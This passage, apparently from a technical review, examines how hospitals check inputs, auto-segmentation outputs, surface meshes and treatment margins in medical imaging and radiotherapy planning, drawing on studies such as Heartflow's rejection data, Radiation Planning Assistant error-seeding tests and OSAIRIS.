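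Software can also check for missing slices. If five 1-mm slices through a 30-mm tumour are missing and the software stacks the rest without a gap, the tumour will appear 25 mm long. The scanner normally stores a position with every slice, and a program can use these positions to detect the missing 5 mm more reliably than a person scrolling through 250 images.

Choosing a slice thickness takes some judgement because it depends on the smallest structure that matters. According to Abramson and colleagues, most CT detectors can record slices of 0.5 to 0.625 mm, but departments often combine these into thicker ones to reduce noise and save storage. When a structure only partly fills a slice, whoever segments it has to include the whole slice or leave it out. With 5-mm slices, either choice can put the end of a tumour several millimetres from its true position. Some MRI sequences also leave unrecorded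 gaps between slices. Even on CT, surface models reproduce thin bone poorly, as *DICOM segmentation and STL creation for 3D printing* reports for the floor of the eye socket. A surgeon could mistake the resulting hole in the model for a fracture.

Before a contrast scan, somebody has to know which vessels the surgeon needs to see. Abramson and colleagues describe a 71-day-old boy with a neuroblastoma, a childhood tumour, at the point where the aorta divides. Staff injected the contrast agent into an upper limb, and the large vein below the kidneys and the pelvic veins did not show up on the CT. They caught the problem before building a model from the inadequate scan, but the baby needed a second CT. This time they injected the agent into a lower limb, which made the veins clearly visible, and they built the model from that scan.

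Motion and metal degrade particular parts of a scan, so the same scan can be good enough for one model and useless for another. Streaks from dental work may ruin a jaw model without affecting a model of the neck vessels lower down. *Exploring CT pixel and voxel size effect on anatomic modeling* describes how staff remove artefacts from jaw models and then smooth the sharp edges. Unless staff record where they made these changes, a surgeon can't tell which parts of the surface came from the scan.

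A mistake in the request can go unnoticed however carefully reviewers compare the model with the scan. Kisling and colleagues describe a doctor who intends an unusual radiation dose but leaves the default in the form. Later reviewers see the normal dose for that kind of patient and have no reason to question it. The physicists in Court and colleagues' study caught most of the wrong prescriptions in finished plans, but they had the intended dose to compare with. In surgery, a similar mistake might leave a surgeon who needed to see the veins with a standard liver model showing only the arteries and tumour.

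### When a reviewer can refuse the scan

The figures on input checks are unusually good for coronary flow analysis, because the company Heartflow refuses scans it considers unfit and records why. In *Determinants of Rejection Rate for Coronary CT Angiography Fractional Flow Reserve Analysis*, Pontone, Weir-McCall and colleagues (2019) studied scans that hospitals sent to the company. Heartflow's system automatically refused files with slices 1 mm thick or more, pixels of 0.5 mm or more, or missing data. Technologists then looked for stents, bypass grafts and arteries that the scan had cut off, none of which the analysis could handle.

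To assess image quality, the technologists scored each artefact by its type, length and position, taking into account the width of the artery and whether the artefact covered a narrowing. They refused a scan if it had an uninterpretable stretch of artery longer than 30 mm, if one artery system had two uninterpretable stretches longer than 5 mm, or if each of the three systems had one longer than 5 mm.

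Heartflow refused 80 of 2,778 scans (2.9 per cent) in a research registry and 892 of 10,416 (8.6 per cent) in everyday practice. The abstract gives the second figure as 8.4 per cent because it divides by a larger total. Another 205 everyday scans had already failed the automatic check, so about 10 per cent of all everyday submissions produced no result. Heartflow told hospitals why it had refused a scan, and if they could fix the problem and resubmit, Pontone and colleagues did not count the case as a rejection. The share refused at the first attempt was therefore presumably higher.

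Motion was a reason for 729 of the 892 refusals in everyday practice, or about 82 per cent, although the paper's abstract gives 64 per cent. Each extra heartbeat per minute raised the odds of refusal by about 6 per cent, so ten extra beats raised them by roughly 80 per cent. Each extra 0.1 mm of slice thickness raised the odds by about a third. Slower scanners, weaker contrast in the aorta and a wider field of view also predicted refusal.

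Image noise did not. Pontone and colleagues suggest that staff may choose thicker slices because they look less noisy, even though the software needs thinner ones. If so, a radiologist could in good faith approve a scan as good for diagnosis when it is poor for modelling, so the reviewer has to check specifically whether the scan is suitable for modelling.

A smaller study, *Valuable Predictors for Non-measurability of Fractional Flow Reserve* (Nonaka, Yahagi and colleagues, 2024), found similar results. Heartflow could not analyse 21 of 307 scans from a Tokyo hospital, or 6.8 per cent. Motion spoiled 16 of them. In four others, calcium in the artery wall looked larger than it was and hid the channel, an effect known as blooming. Among patients with a heart rate of 63 or less and a calcium score of 729 or less, Heartflow rejected only one scan. When both values were higher, it rejected about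 30 per cent. The researchers chose and tested these cut-offs on the same few rejections, so the cut-offs will probably perform less well elsewhere. Still, staff can measure the pulse before the scan and often lower it with a beta-blocker, which would prevent some rejections.

*Improving CT-Derived Fractional Flow Reserve Analysis* gives published rejection rates of 2 to 33 per cent and attributes the spread mainly to differences in how hospitals acquire the images. *FFR-CT*, a 2026 review, gives 3 to 25 per cent. Doctors also decide which scans to send, and they are unlikely to send one that looks unusable. A low rejection rate may therefore mean that the scans are good, that doctors have already filtered them, or that the limits are lenient. Heartflow funded Pontone and colleagues' study, and Heartflow technologists decided which scans to reject. The study didn't test whether the rejected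 scans would have given wrong values.

Refusing scans also makes the product look more accurate than it is across all the patients who need a result. In the PACIFIC-1 trial, researchers excluded 25 per cent of the flow analyses, mainly for poor image quality. *CT derived fractional flow reserve* (Rodriguez-Lozano, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) reports an area under the curve above 0.9 for the rest. The area under the curve measures how well a test separates diseased from healthy cases, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It fell to 0.79 when the researchers counted the missing results as positive. Refusing a scan is still better for a patient who would otherwise have received a convincing but wrong result, provided that somebody arranges another test.

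### The 2023 hazard tests

Heartflow's figures don't show how many bad scans its reviewers let through. Measuring that requires planting errors, as Nealon and colleagues did at three approval steps of the Radiation Planning Assistant. Participants joined by video call, watched a training video and worked through mock patients while voicing any concerns. They believed they were evaluating how easy the software was to use, and nobody told them that some cases might contain errors.

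| Approval step | Reviewers | Cases each | Errors each | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment request, original layout | 4 oncology residents | 10 | 2 | 75% |
| Treatment request, new layout | 5 new residents | 10 | 2 | 100% |
| CT scan | 5 radiation therapists | 15 | 3 | 87% or 83% |
| Contours, before the software fix | 1 physicist | 10 | 2 | 50% |
| Contours, after the fix | 3 physicists | 5 | 1 | 0% |

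The four residents compared each request with the hospital's prescription. One request contained the wrong dose, and all four caught it. Another listed the wrong lymph node groups for a head and neck patient, and two residents missed it. The residents complained that the form showed the node selections in a dense list, so the developers separated the left side of the neck from the right. Five new residents then reviewed the same ten patients and caught both errors.

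The new layout probably helped, but the groups were tiny. If the layout had made no difference and two of the nine residents would have missed the lymph node error anyway, there was about a one in six chance that both would be in the first group. Nealon and colleagues planned to gather more feedback before releasing the software.

The therapists could scroll through the CT in three planes. In one scan the field of view cut off part of the patient, in another the software had misplaced the isocentre, and in a third a reference point that sets the edge of the treatment field was in the wrong place. Four therapists caught all three errors. The fifth named every error aloud and clearly understood the danger, but was distracted by the surroundings and approved all the scans.

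The paper reports the overall result inconsistently. In its results table, the fifth therapist caught one error out of three, which makes the average 87 per cent, but the abstract gives 83 per cent. If this therapist approved every scan, as the text states, the group stopped only 12 of the 15 faulty scans, or 80 per cent. The therapist saw the errors easily but did not act on them, so better images or more anatomy training would not have helped. Reviewers might be less likely to approve a scan absent-mindedly if they had to type in the number of slices or click on the isocentre instead of answering six yes-or-no questions.

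In the contour test, the physicists had to upload a file of contours, match the name of every structure to the software's own list, and then page through a PDF of the slices. The researchers had deleted ten slices from one patient's cervical cancer target and one side of another patient's target on every slice. They expected the software to warn of large edits in both cases. The first physicist found one of the two errors, but during the session a software fault caused the system to report no edits even though slices were missing.

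The team stopped the test and repaired the software. They also dropped the one-sided target, because physicists said that judging a target's accuracy was the doctor's job. Because time was short, they restarted with five cases and only one error, the deleted slices. All three remaining physicists missed it. If physicists normally caught 63 per cent of such gaps, three in a row would still miss one about one time in twenty, so this result doesn't prove that they never notice them.

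The results contradicted the team's earlier risk analysis, in which they had scored a field of view that was too small as harder to detect (8 out of 10) than missing contour slices (5 out of 10). The reviewers' confidence was no better a guide. The physicists rated theirs at 4 out of 5 on average, and the distracted therapist gave a 5.

### Matching the check to the reviewer

Nealon and colleagues concluded that contour approval should not count as quality assurance for the contours, and that an oncologist must review them thoroughly before approving the final plan. This recommendation removes a false reassurance, but the study did not test whether oncologists would find the missing slices. It also relies heavily on a single review. Kisling and colleagues had already rated a doctor's failure to review the plan properly as practically undetectable, and none of their extra safeguards reduced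 that risk.

The therapists could see the scan itself, had a short list of questions and saw the check as their job. The physicists had none of these advantages and also had to do several clerical tasks. The two groups' conditions differed in too many ways for the tests to show which difference mattered most, but a check is likely to work best where the reviewer can see the evidence and expects to be responsible for the answer.

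For a surgical model, the technologist would check coverage, motion and contrast while the patient is still at the scanner and the scan can be repeated. The surgeon would confirm the side and the structures to include, since only the surgeon knows for certain what was intended. Before the scanner deletes the original images, the 3D lab would check that it has received the right scan and that the slices are thin enough. If the lab has doubts about the request, it should ask the surgeon before building the model, because a surgeon who receives a convincing model of the wrong structures may not realise that anything is missing.

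## Checking the segmentation

Segmentation programs make mistakes even on good scans. For example, a liver model built from a thin-slice CT in the right contrast phase can still be missing a vein. Once the program has labelled the voxels, a reviewer can check the result by laying it over the scan.

### Going through the slices

A program can leave out part of a structure or include parts of neighbouring structures. To find wrongly included areas, reviewers follow the outline and check that everything inside it belongs there. Omissions have no outline to follow, so reviewers have to find each vessel on the scan first and then check whether the program labelled it.

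For the liver model, a thorough review could go like this:

1. Choose a window (the range of grey values that the screen displays) to suit the tissue. Chupetlovska and colleagues show a lung lesion whose outline encloses 4.7 cm³ on a soft-tissue window and 10.8 cm³ on a lung window. Display the label as a thin line, because a solid colour covers the border.
2. Scroll through the axial slices, the horizontal cross-sections, starting above the liver and finishing below it. Look for places where the outline takes in stomach, bowel or muscle.
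3. Hide the outline and trace each large vein outwards from its trunk, one at a time. Turn the outline back on at every fork to see whether both branches have a label.
4. Go to each point where a label ends and look at the next few slices. If the vein continues on the scan, the label is too short.
5. Scroll through the coronal and sagittal planes, which show the body from the front and the side. It is easy to scroll past one unlabelled axial slice, but from the side it appears as a slit right through the organ.
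6. Compare structures that come in pairs. The liver has no twin, but if one kidney or salivary gland is much smaller than the other, look again. The difference may be real, for instance after surgery, and a program can also make the same mistake on both sides.
7. Rotate the 3D shape and look for detached pieces, sharp corners and labels on the wrong structure.

These steps are based on how programs are known to fail, not on a trial of the procedure. Checking three planes at two seconds an image could take nearly half an hour, so a busy reviewer might trace only the vessels near the tumour.

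The 3D view comes last because it is much better at showing spills than omissions. A spill shows up as a bump or a stray fragment. But the view contains only the voxels that the program labelled, so a missed vein looks the same as no vein. A surgeon would have to know that the patient has a vein there to notice the gap, and liver veins branch differently from person to person. A surface view can also hide holes inside a structure. Chupetlovska and colleagues warn that small unlabelled patches within a lesion barely change its volume and are easy to overlook.

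### What goes wrong, and how often

Temple and Rowbottom (2024), in *Gross failure rates and failure modes for a commercial AI‐based auto‐segmentation algorithm*, ran the program Mirada DLC Expert on the CT scans of 500 head and neck patients. They compared its outlines of the brainstem, the lower jaw and the two parotid salivary glands with outlines experts had drawn by hand. They counted an outline as a gross failure if its Dice coefficient was more than three standard deviations below the mean for that organ in 50 other patients.

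Of the 2,000 outlines, 44 fell below the limit. An expert inspected all 44 and attributed 20 to errors in the manual outline. The program had failed in the other 24, or 1.2 per cent of the total. Fifteen of these failures involved unusual anatomy, four involved streaks from dental metal and three involved an unusual position on the scanner table. Two had no obvious cause.

In one patient, the program included a metal surgical plate in its outline of the jaw. In another, its outline of a parotid gland stopped at the level where dental streak artifacts began. In a third, whose head was rolled by about 7 degrees, the brainstem outline was too short. A reviewer would have a good chance of spotting both short outlines by looking a few slices beyond each end of them.

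The 1.2 per cent is a rate per outline, but a reviewer approves all of a patient's outlines together. The 24 failures affected at least 11 patients, because the jaw outline failed in 11, and at most 24. Between 2.2 and 4.8 per cent of patients therefore had at least one failed outline. The rate per patient rises with the number of organs outlined. *Comprehensive and clinically accurate head and neck cancer organs-at-risk delineation* describes a program that outlines 42 organs, and 98 per cent of its outlines needed minor revision or none. If the other 2 per cent fell at random, 57 per cent of patients would have at least one outline that needed more than a minor revision. The real share is probably lower, because failures tend to cluster in patients with unusual anatomy.

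Temple and Rowbottom's limits also differed widely between organs. An outline failed if its Dice score was below 0.85 for the jaw or 0.51 for the right parotid. The jaw's higher failure rate (2.2 per cent, against 0.8 for the right parotid) may therefore partly reflect its stricter limit. The study looked only for gross failures, so it gives no rate for smaller errors that could still matter. Temple and Rowbottom suggest that inspecting every outline may soon become unnecessary (see "Directing the reviewer to likely errors").

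In *Clinical evaluation of novel deep learning‐based auto‐segmentation software*, Tozuka, Saito and colleagues (2026) tested a program called RatoGuide on 35 chest scans and 34 scans of the male pelvis. They included difficult patients on purpose, and more than half of the patients had something unusual, such as a collapsed lung, a pacemaker, an artificial hip or a gel spacer next to the rectum. Two oncologists and two physicists rated every outline from 1 to 5. An outline failed if at least two of them thought that it needed to be completely redrawn or that the program had not recognised the organ.

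By this standard, about 3 per cent of outlines failed in ordinary patients and 16 per cent in unusual ones. Anatomy accounted for 35 of the 49 failures and image artefacts for ten, while four were unexplained. None of the heart outlines failed in patients with pacemakers, despite the metal streaks in their scans. Goddard, in *Evaluation of multiple-vendor AI autocontouring solutions*, also found that unusual anatomy led to a small number of poor results among three suppliers' programs.

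Reviewers should take extra care with patients who have had surgery or whose organs have shifted, but they should check the segmentations of ordinary patients too. The program failed to outline the oesophagus acceptably in 3 of 19 ordinary patients, probably because the oesophagus is hard to distinguish from its surroundings on a CT without contrast.

### When the score and the reviewer disagree

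Tozuka and colleagues also compared each outline with the manual one used in treatment, treating a Dice score above 0.8 as good agreement. These scores often did not match the reviewers' ratings.

| Organ | Dice above 0.8 | Failed, ordinary patients | Failed, unusual patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | 100% | 0% | 27% |
| Rectum | 88% | 0% | 17% |
| Aorta | 86% | 10% | 60% |
| Prostate | 41% | 0% | 0% |
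| Seminal vesicles | 18% | 0% | 38% |
| Oesophagus | 15% | 16% | 40% |
| Superior vena cava | 9% | 0% | 13% |

All four failed heart outlines had a Dice score above 0.8, as did at least six of the 11 failed aorta outlines. Every prostate outline passed, although most scored below 0.8. This is partly because Dice penalises small structures heavily, and partly because the reviewers were judging how much work it would take to correct each outline. A ragged border on every slice takes a long time to fix, even if the overlap is high.

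In the reviewers' ratings, a score of 3 counted as a success, although it meant the outline needed revision before clinical use. The prostate's failure rate of zero therefore means only that no outline had to be redone from scratch. Tozuka and colleagues say that targets such as the prostate need rigorous slice-by-slice revision.

Some oesophagus outlines ended abruptly, but the reviewers passed them because the missing slices are easy to add. Passing them makes sense for estimating workload, but it assumes that the next person will notice that the outline is too short. The missing liver vein would pass for the same reason, since a technologist who noticed the gap could draw the vein in a minute or two. A department that wants to know how safe a program is should count omissions separately, even if they are quick to fix.

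Ratings are also hard to compare between studies. An abstract in ESTRO's *Abstract Book PART II* (2026), from the European radiotherapy society's congress, describes a search that found 132 papers in which clinicians rated automatic outlines, using 126 different scales. If one supplier advertises 95 per cent "acceptable" outlines and another 90 per cent, the difference may come entirely from how the scales are worded.

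Distance measures detect outlines that end too early better than Dice does, but only if they include the missing slices. In Tozuka and colleagues' study, HD95 rose sharply when the oesophagus outline ended early, while Dice changed little. Temple and Rowbottom tried a two-dimensional HD95 that compares outlines one slice at a time and skips any slice where one of the outlines is absent. For the short parotid outline, it gave 7.6 mm, well under their limit of 22.8 mm, because it skipped the slices the program had missed.

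The RatoGuide study took place at a single hospital and didn't measure how much experts there differ from one another. Two of its authors own shares in the company that makes the program, and one of them is on the company's board.

### The OSAIRIS test

Failure rates don't show whether clinicians find the faults when they edit the outlines. *OSAIRIS* (Constantinou, Hoole and Wong, 2025) tested this for an open-source program of the same name, which outlines healthy organs in the head and neck and in the male pelvis for a clinician to edit. The paper also tested the program's accuracy and the time it saves. The program was developed from software that already met commercial engineering standards, but according to the University of Cambridge, dealing with the clinical risk took more than another 18 months.

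In a safety test called "Mystery Shopping", the team examined whether clinicians would notice and correct errors in the program's output. The clinicians removed 72 per cent of the errors in head and neck cases and 81 per cent in prostate cases. The team also found signs of anchoring, meaning that the clinicians' final outlines were biased towards the program's. The effect seemed stronger for some structures than for others, so a single percentage may hide large differences between organs.

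The precision of the 72 per cent figure depends on the number of errors, which the abstract doesn't give. If clinicians removed 18 of 25 errors, for example, the true rate could be from about 51 to 88 per cent. If they removed 180 of 250, the range would be about 66 to 77 per cent.

These rates are also per error. If clinicians have a 72 per cent chance of finding each error, independently of the others, they will fully correct 52 per cent of cases with two errors and 37 per cent of cases with three.

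If reviewers removed 72 per cent of Temple and Rowbottom's 24 gross failures, about seven would remain among the 500 patients. This estimate is rough because gross failures may be easier to see than the errors in the OSAIRIS test, but they are also rarer, and people are more likely to miss rare faults. For surgical models, the removal rate applies only to labels that someone edits on the slices.

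Editing the program's outlines instead of drawing them by hand saved an average of 30.3 minutes (67 per cent) in head and neck cases and 5.4 minutes (36 per cent) in prostate cases. By these figures, head and neck contouring fell from about 45 minutes to 15, and prostate contouring from about 15 to just under 10. Reviewers also finish faster when they overlook errors, so a hospital should measure missed errors in the same cases.

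The Hausdorff distance tracked editing time better than Dice did. Its Spearman rank correlation with editing time was 0.70, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. The Kendall coefficient was 0.52, so if there were no ties, the outline with the larger Hausdorff distance took longer to edit in about 76 per cent of pairs. The Hausdorff distance probably did better because it measures the largest error, which somebody then has to redraw. But Tozuka and colleagues' short oesophagus outlines had poor Hausdorff distances and were still quick to fix.

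In another part of the study, clinicians rated outlines without knowing where they came from, and rated the "gold standard" outlines drawn by clinicians no higher than the program's. The program may be about as good as a clinician on typical cases, or the ratings may have been too coarse or too inconsistent to reveal a difference. In either case, the program's outlines still need to be checked for occasional bad failures.

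### Can reviewers tell which errors matter?

A reviewer who can't correct everything needs to know which faults would affect treatment. In radiotherapy, researchers can calculate the dose with the automated outline and with the corrected one, and see whether the difference matters.

Tozuka and colleagues did this for their 34 pelvic patients, using the dose that each patient had received. Five bladders and seven rectums appeared to break a dose limit according to the program's outlines but met it according to the manual ones. Mistakes of this kind could make staff replan a good treatment. The opposite mistake is more dangerous, and it happened once, when a plan that broke the limit seemed to meet it. The program left out the part of the rectum next to the target, where the dose was highest, and so underestimated the dose to the hottest 2 per cent of the rectum by 4.25 gray. The four reviewers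 had apparently passed this outline, since the only visual failures that Tozuka and colleagues note among the changed results were for the bladder.

An obvious error can also be harmless. Another abstract from ESTRO covers 33 months of clinical use of automatic head and neck outlines. For most structures, under 2 per cent of outlines differed from the clinicians' corrected versions by more than the allowed amount. For the thin muscles of the throat wall, about 20 per cent did, but the effect on the average dose was close to zero. These figures may overstate the program's accuracy, because an error that a clinician failed to correct counts as perfect agreement.

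Experts are not very good at predicting by eye how a change to a target outline will affect the radiation dose. In *Clinician-AI Performance Comparison on Contour Corrections*, Kamath summarises experiments published with Willmann, Mercado and other colleagues in 2024 and 2025. Four radiation oncologists and three medical physicists assessed 54 altered target outlines from 14 patients with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, and judged how each change would affect the dose to nearby healthy organs.

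They labelled 46 per cent of the harmless changes as "worse", and none of them recognised the changes that improved the dose. Agreement between experts, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.33 to 0.74. Kappa corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two experts each call 70 per cent of the changes "worse" and the rest "not worse", they would agree on 58 per cent by chance. A kappa of 0.33 would then mean that they agree on about 72 per cent of the changes, and a kappa of 0.74 on about 89 per cent.

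A neural network that predicts the dose directly from the outlines took seconds, and its estimates followed the reference dose more closely than the experts' did. In a related experiment, AutoDoseRank, a program that uses such predictions to rank alternative outlines, outperformed three of four oncologists.

The experiments support using a dose calculation or prediction to decide which edits to healthy organs to make. They don't show that the network assesses target outlines better overall. A target outline that is too small will usually spare the healthy organs but may leave part of the tumour untreated, and a ranking based only on organ dose could favour it. Experts also rarely have to guess doses in ordinary work, because they have planning software. Still, if reviewers mistake nearly half of the harmless changes for harmful ones, they will probably spend a lot of time on edits that don't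 help the patient.

Peer reviewers' labels don't clearly match the size of the changes either. *The quantitative impact of joint peer review with a specialist radiologist* found no difference in geometric measures between 85 outlines with "major" changes and 14 with "minor" ones. With only 14 outlines in the minor group, the study could easily have missed a difference. The reviewers may also have been right to ignore size, since a few millimetres next to the spinal cord can matter more than a centimetre elsewhere.

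Surgical models usually have no dose to calculate, so the closest equivalent is to check whether an edit would change a measurement or the planned cut. Correcting a 3 mm error in the outline of the far side of the liver probably wouldn't, but correcting the same error in a vein beside the tumour might. It therefore makes sense to find out where the surgeon intends to cut before deciding which borders to inspect most closely.

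### When is an edit an improvement?

Because experts draw the same border differently, nobody can be sure that a small edit is an improvement.

A simplified model shows why. Suppose experts' borders scatter around their consensus with a standard deviation of 2 mm, and a clinician replaces the program's border with the one they would have drawn from scratch. If the program's border was 1 mm from the consensus, the clinician's will be further away 62 per cent of the time. This falls to 32 per cent if the program's border was 2 mm away, and to about 1 per cent if it was 5 mm away. The edit is equally likely to improve or worsen the border when the program's error is about two-thirds of the standard deviation, here about 1.3 mm.

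The consensus can be wrong too, especially if the experts all learned the same habit. In TOPGEAR, a stomach cancer treatment trial, specialists checked the radiotherapy outlines before treatment. An abstract in ESTRO's *Abstract Book PART I* (2026) reports that a second expert review found consistent errors even in cases that had passed. The first reviewers may have missed these errors, or the second may have applied a different standard.

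Individual reviewers also differ in how strict they are. In another study presented at the ESTRO congress, one radiation therapist consistently rated colleagues' outlines lower than others did. If that therapist were the only reviewer of the program's output, they would probably rate it lower and edit it more than a more lenient colleague would.

Studies that use one expert's outline as the reference can't show whether edits help. If the same person draws the reference and edits the program's outline, the edits will bring the two closer even if other experts would have preferred the original. In a fairer test, several experts would outline the same scans independently and someone else would edit the program's outline. The edits have helped if they bring the program's outline closer to the experts' outlines.

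A department could do this on a small scale by having three or four people outline the same ten scans. If their liver borders typically differ by 2 mm, 1-mm edits are hardly worth the time unless the border lies next to something critical. Reconnecting the lost vein, by contrast, corrects an error of 40 mm.

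## Checking the surface, alignment and measurements

Suppose a reviewer has reconnected the liver vein, so every label now follows the scan. The model can still mislead the surgeon because the tumour remains 5 mm from its true position among the veins. The restored vein passes 6 mm from the tumour in the patient, but the gap in the model could be anything from 1 to 11 mm, depending on the direction of the shift. The software also turns the labels into a surface and measures it, and a review of the labels can't catch mistakes in those steps because it happens before them.

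### How a correct label becomes a wrong surface

A common method for building a mesh, called marching cubes, goes through the labels in blocks of eight neighbouring voxels and places small triangles wherever the label changes from inside to outside. The result looks like a staircase, so the software usually smooths it. In Laplacian smoothing, every corner of the mesh moves part of the way towards the average position of its neighbours:

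new position = old position + λ × (average position of neighbours − old position)

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the strength. On a nearly flat surface the corners hardly move. On a narrow tube, the average position lies inside the tube, so each pass makes the tube thinner.

A vein 4 mm wide might have 18 mesh corners around its circumference, each with two neighbours around the tube and two along it. With λ at 0.5, 20 smoothing passes would narrow the vein to about 3 mm. On a round organ 160 mm across, with corners equally far apart, the same passes would move the surface by about 0.03 mm. Someone who judges the smoothing by how the liver looks would therefore see nothing wrong. Some programs limit the shrinkage by pushing the surface back out after each pass.

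Smoothing the labels before building the mesh causes different faults. Say the software counts voxels inside a structure as 1 and those outside as 0, averages each voxel with its neighbour on either side, and keeps those averaging more than a half. A wall one voxel thick averages a third and disappears, while a gap one voxel wide between two vessels averages two-thirds and fills in. The same setting can therefore open a hole in the thin floor of the eye socket and falsely join two neighbouring veins.

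A program can look for some of these faults by counting. For a closed mesh,

corners − edges + triangles = 2 × (separate pieces − tunnels)

The Euler characteristic of a vein tree's surface is 2 if the tree is in one piece with no loops. If smoothing joins two branches, they form a loop and the value falls to 0. A detached fragment raises it from 2 to 4. Someone also has to look at the surface, because the value is still 2 if there is both a false bridge and a detached fragment, or if a vein ends too early.

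### Putting the surface back on the scan

Reviewers can find most surface faults by opening the finished surface over the original scan. The viewer draws a thin line where the surface cuts each slice, and the reviewer checks whether the line follows the edges in the image. The check should use the exported file that the surgeon or printer will receive, because it may contain errors that an earlier version did not. Comparing the surface only with the labels would miss any error already in the labels.

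| Fault | How it can arise | Matching check |
|---|---|---|
| Thin wall or narrow vessel lost | Smoothing, or reducing the number of triangles | Final surface over the source slices, at the thinnest places |
| False hole or bridge | Smoothing of the labels | Count pieces and tunnels, then inspect each suspect place on the slices |
| Wrong scale | Missing units or wrong slice spacing | Compare one distance in each of three directions on scan and model |
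| Wrong side | Software reverses an axis during export | Compare the final file with the side recorded in the original scan |
| Misaligned scan phases | The patient breathed differently | Compare vessel forks near the target in both phases |
| Misplaced landmark | A point lies off the structure, or the measuring plane is tilted | Open the source slices at each end of the measurement |

A correct surface can look wrong on a single slice. In *Feasibility of FreeSurfer Processing for T1-Weighted Brain Images of 5-Year-Olds*, Pulli, Silver and colleagues (2022) found brain surfaces that appeared broken in one plane but normal in another. For one common kind of error, they rejected a brain region only if the fault was clear on two adjacent slices. A surgical reviewer can likewise check a second plane before correcting anything.

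Scale errors are hard to see on a screen, where a model can fill the window at any size. The STL format, which many 3D printers use, stores coordinates without a unit. If one program writes inches and the next reads millimetres, the model shrinks by a factor of 25.4, which is obvious in the print. Wrong slice spacing is harder to notice. If the slices are 2.5 mm apart and the software uses 3 mm, the model is 20 per cent too long from head to foot but correct in the other two directions, so checking only its width would not reveal the error.

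Printing can also change the shape, since plastic can warp and cleaning can remove thin parts. Staff can measure the same three distances on the print with callipers. For a guide that will direct a saw or drill, they could also scan the print and overlay the scan on the digital model, because three measurements cover little of the shape.

The overlay check can miss a left-right error if the viewer has mirrored the scan along with the surface, so the reviewer needs to compare the model with the orientation stored in the original scan. In the abdomen, the liver's position shows which side is which, but a model of a single knee has no such clue.

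A reviewer can also miss misaligned phases by checking each surface only on the phase it came from. In the liver example, the tumour surface fits the arterial images and the vein surface fits the venous ones, but the distance between them is wrong. To catch this, the reviewer has to compare the position of anatomy visible in both phases, such as a small cyst or a fork in a vessel near the tumour. The spine isn't a good guide because it hardly moves when the patient breathes. If the software used certain points to align the scans, the reviewer should test others, because the software has already made those points fit.

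For measurements, the reviewer should be able to click on either end of the line and see that point on the original slices. The angle of the measuring plane matters too. A plane that cuts a round tube at a tilt shows an oval, and its longest diameter is

measured diameter = true diameter / cos(tilt)

If the measurement plane is tilted by 30 degrees, a 24 mm opening measures 27.7 mm, which could lead a team to choose too large an artificial heart valve. The tilt is visible when the plane is viewed from the side.

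### Can physicists see a wrong margin?

If someone enters the wrong margin around a radiotherapy target, the planning target volume will be the wrong size even if every contour of the anatomy is correct. In a September 2026 study, Court and colleagues tested whether physicists would notice this error.

Researchers used a prototype of the Radiation Planning Assistant to make prostate plans for 20 patients, half chosen for their difficult anatomy. The protocol required a margin of 4 mm behind the prostate and 6 mm in all other directions, with 5 mm around any lymph nodes. In four plans, the researchers entered 3 mm in every direction instead. In two, they entered a dose of 66 gray instead of 60. One plan contained both errors, so five of the 20 were faulty.

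Five physicists, with between three months and ten years of experience, reviewed the plans in ordinary planning software. They had the protocol but not the form used to enter the margins. The faulty plans met their dose targets for the planning volumes given to the software. When the researchers measured the dose against the correct, larger volumes, the median dose covering 98 per cent of the prostate volume fell from 59.0 to 56.2 gray, below the protocol's minimum of 57.

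Two physicists never commented on margins and missed all four errors. The other three found all four but also flagged many of the 16 plans with correct margins. The table shows their specificity (the share of correct plans they left unflagged) and a calculation of how often their flags would be right.

| Physicist | Correct plans flagged | Specificity | Flags that were right in the study | Flags that would be right if 10% of plans were wrong |
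|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 of 16 | 13% | 4 of 18 | 11% |
| B | 11 of 16 | 31% | 4 of 15 | 14% |
| C | 6 of 16 | 63% | 4 of 10 | 23% |

The last column uses the formula

share of flags that are right = p × sensitivity / [p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)]

where p is the share of plans with a wrong margin. Of 1,000 plans, 100 would be wrong and 900 correct. If they still found every error, Physicist A would flag all 100 wrong plans and about 788 correct ones, and Physicist C all 100 and about 338 correct ones. Staff who learned that 77 to 89 per cent of these warnings were false would probably begin to ignore them.

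Finding all four errors is also weaker evidence of skill when a physicist flags most of the plans. A random pick of 18 of the 20 plans, the number Physicist A flagged, would have a 63 per cent chance of including all four errors. The chance would be 28 per cent for the 15 plans Physicist B flagged and about 4 per cent for the ten Physicist C flagged, so only Physicist C's result is good evidence of an ability to tell wrong margins from right ones.

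The physicists said that margins are hard to measure by hand because they extend in three dimensions and some structures are small. Two used the planning software's measuring tool, and the third used the software to rebuild the margins. Behind the prostate, the wrong margin differed from the correct one by only 1 mm. Planning programs can differ by almost that much when they expand the same shape, so a mismatch there might come from a typing error or just from a difference between programs. In front of the prostate and at its sides, the difference was 3 mm, which should be easier to detect.

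Court and colleagues tried two ways of helping the physicists. In one, used for the last ten patients, they included in each planning target's name whether its margin was standard. They concluded that this made no difference, and the physicists didn't seem to pay much attention to the names. Two of the three physicists had higher specificity in this phase (up from 50 to 75 per cent and from 13 to 50 per cent), but each phase had different patients and only eight plans with correct margins.

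The physicists then reviewed the first ten patients again with an extra outline showing a 5 mm expansion in every direction, but specificity did not improve. The protocol required a margin of 4 or 6 mm around the prostate, so the physicists still had to judge a 1 mm difference from the outline.

Wrong prescriptions were easier to find, and none of the physicists questioned a correct one. Comparing two numbers is much easier than judging the distance between two curved surfaces. The paper reports that reviewers detected 80 per cent of the wrong prescriptions, but the counts in its table give 70 per cent. The table lists one wrong prescription in each phase, which four of the five physicists found in the first phase and three of the five found in the second. The text, however, gives two wrong prescriptions for the second phase.

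The participants preferred solutions that would prevent the error before review. They ranked default margins for each hospital first and a warning when someone changes a default second, ahead of checklists and automatic verification. The developers are adding the defaults and the warning to the software but haven't yet tested whether they work. The study covered only prostate plans and physicists from one institution, so the exact specificities may not apply elsewhere.

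The same difficulty could arise in surgery if a planning program draws a safety zone around a tumour. Software can measure the gap between the surfaces of the tumour and the zone at thousands of points, and it could show the reviewer the smallest and largest gaps next to the intended ones. If someone entered a uniform 3 mm zone by mistake, both measured gaps would be close to 3 mm.

### Does correcting the intermediate steps change the result?

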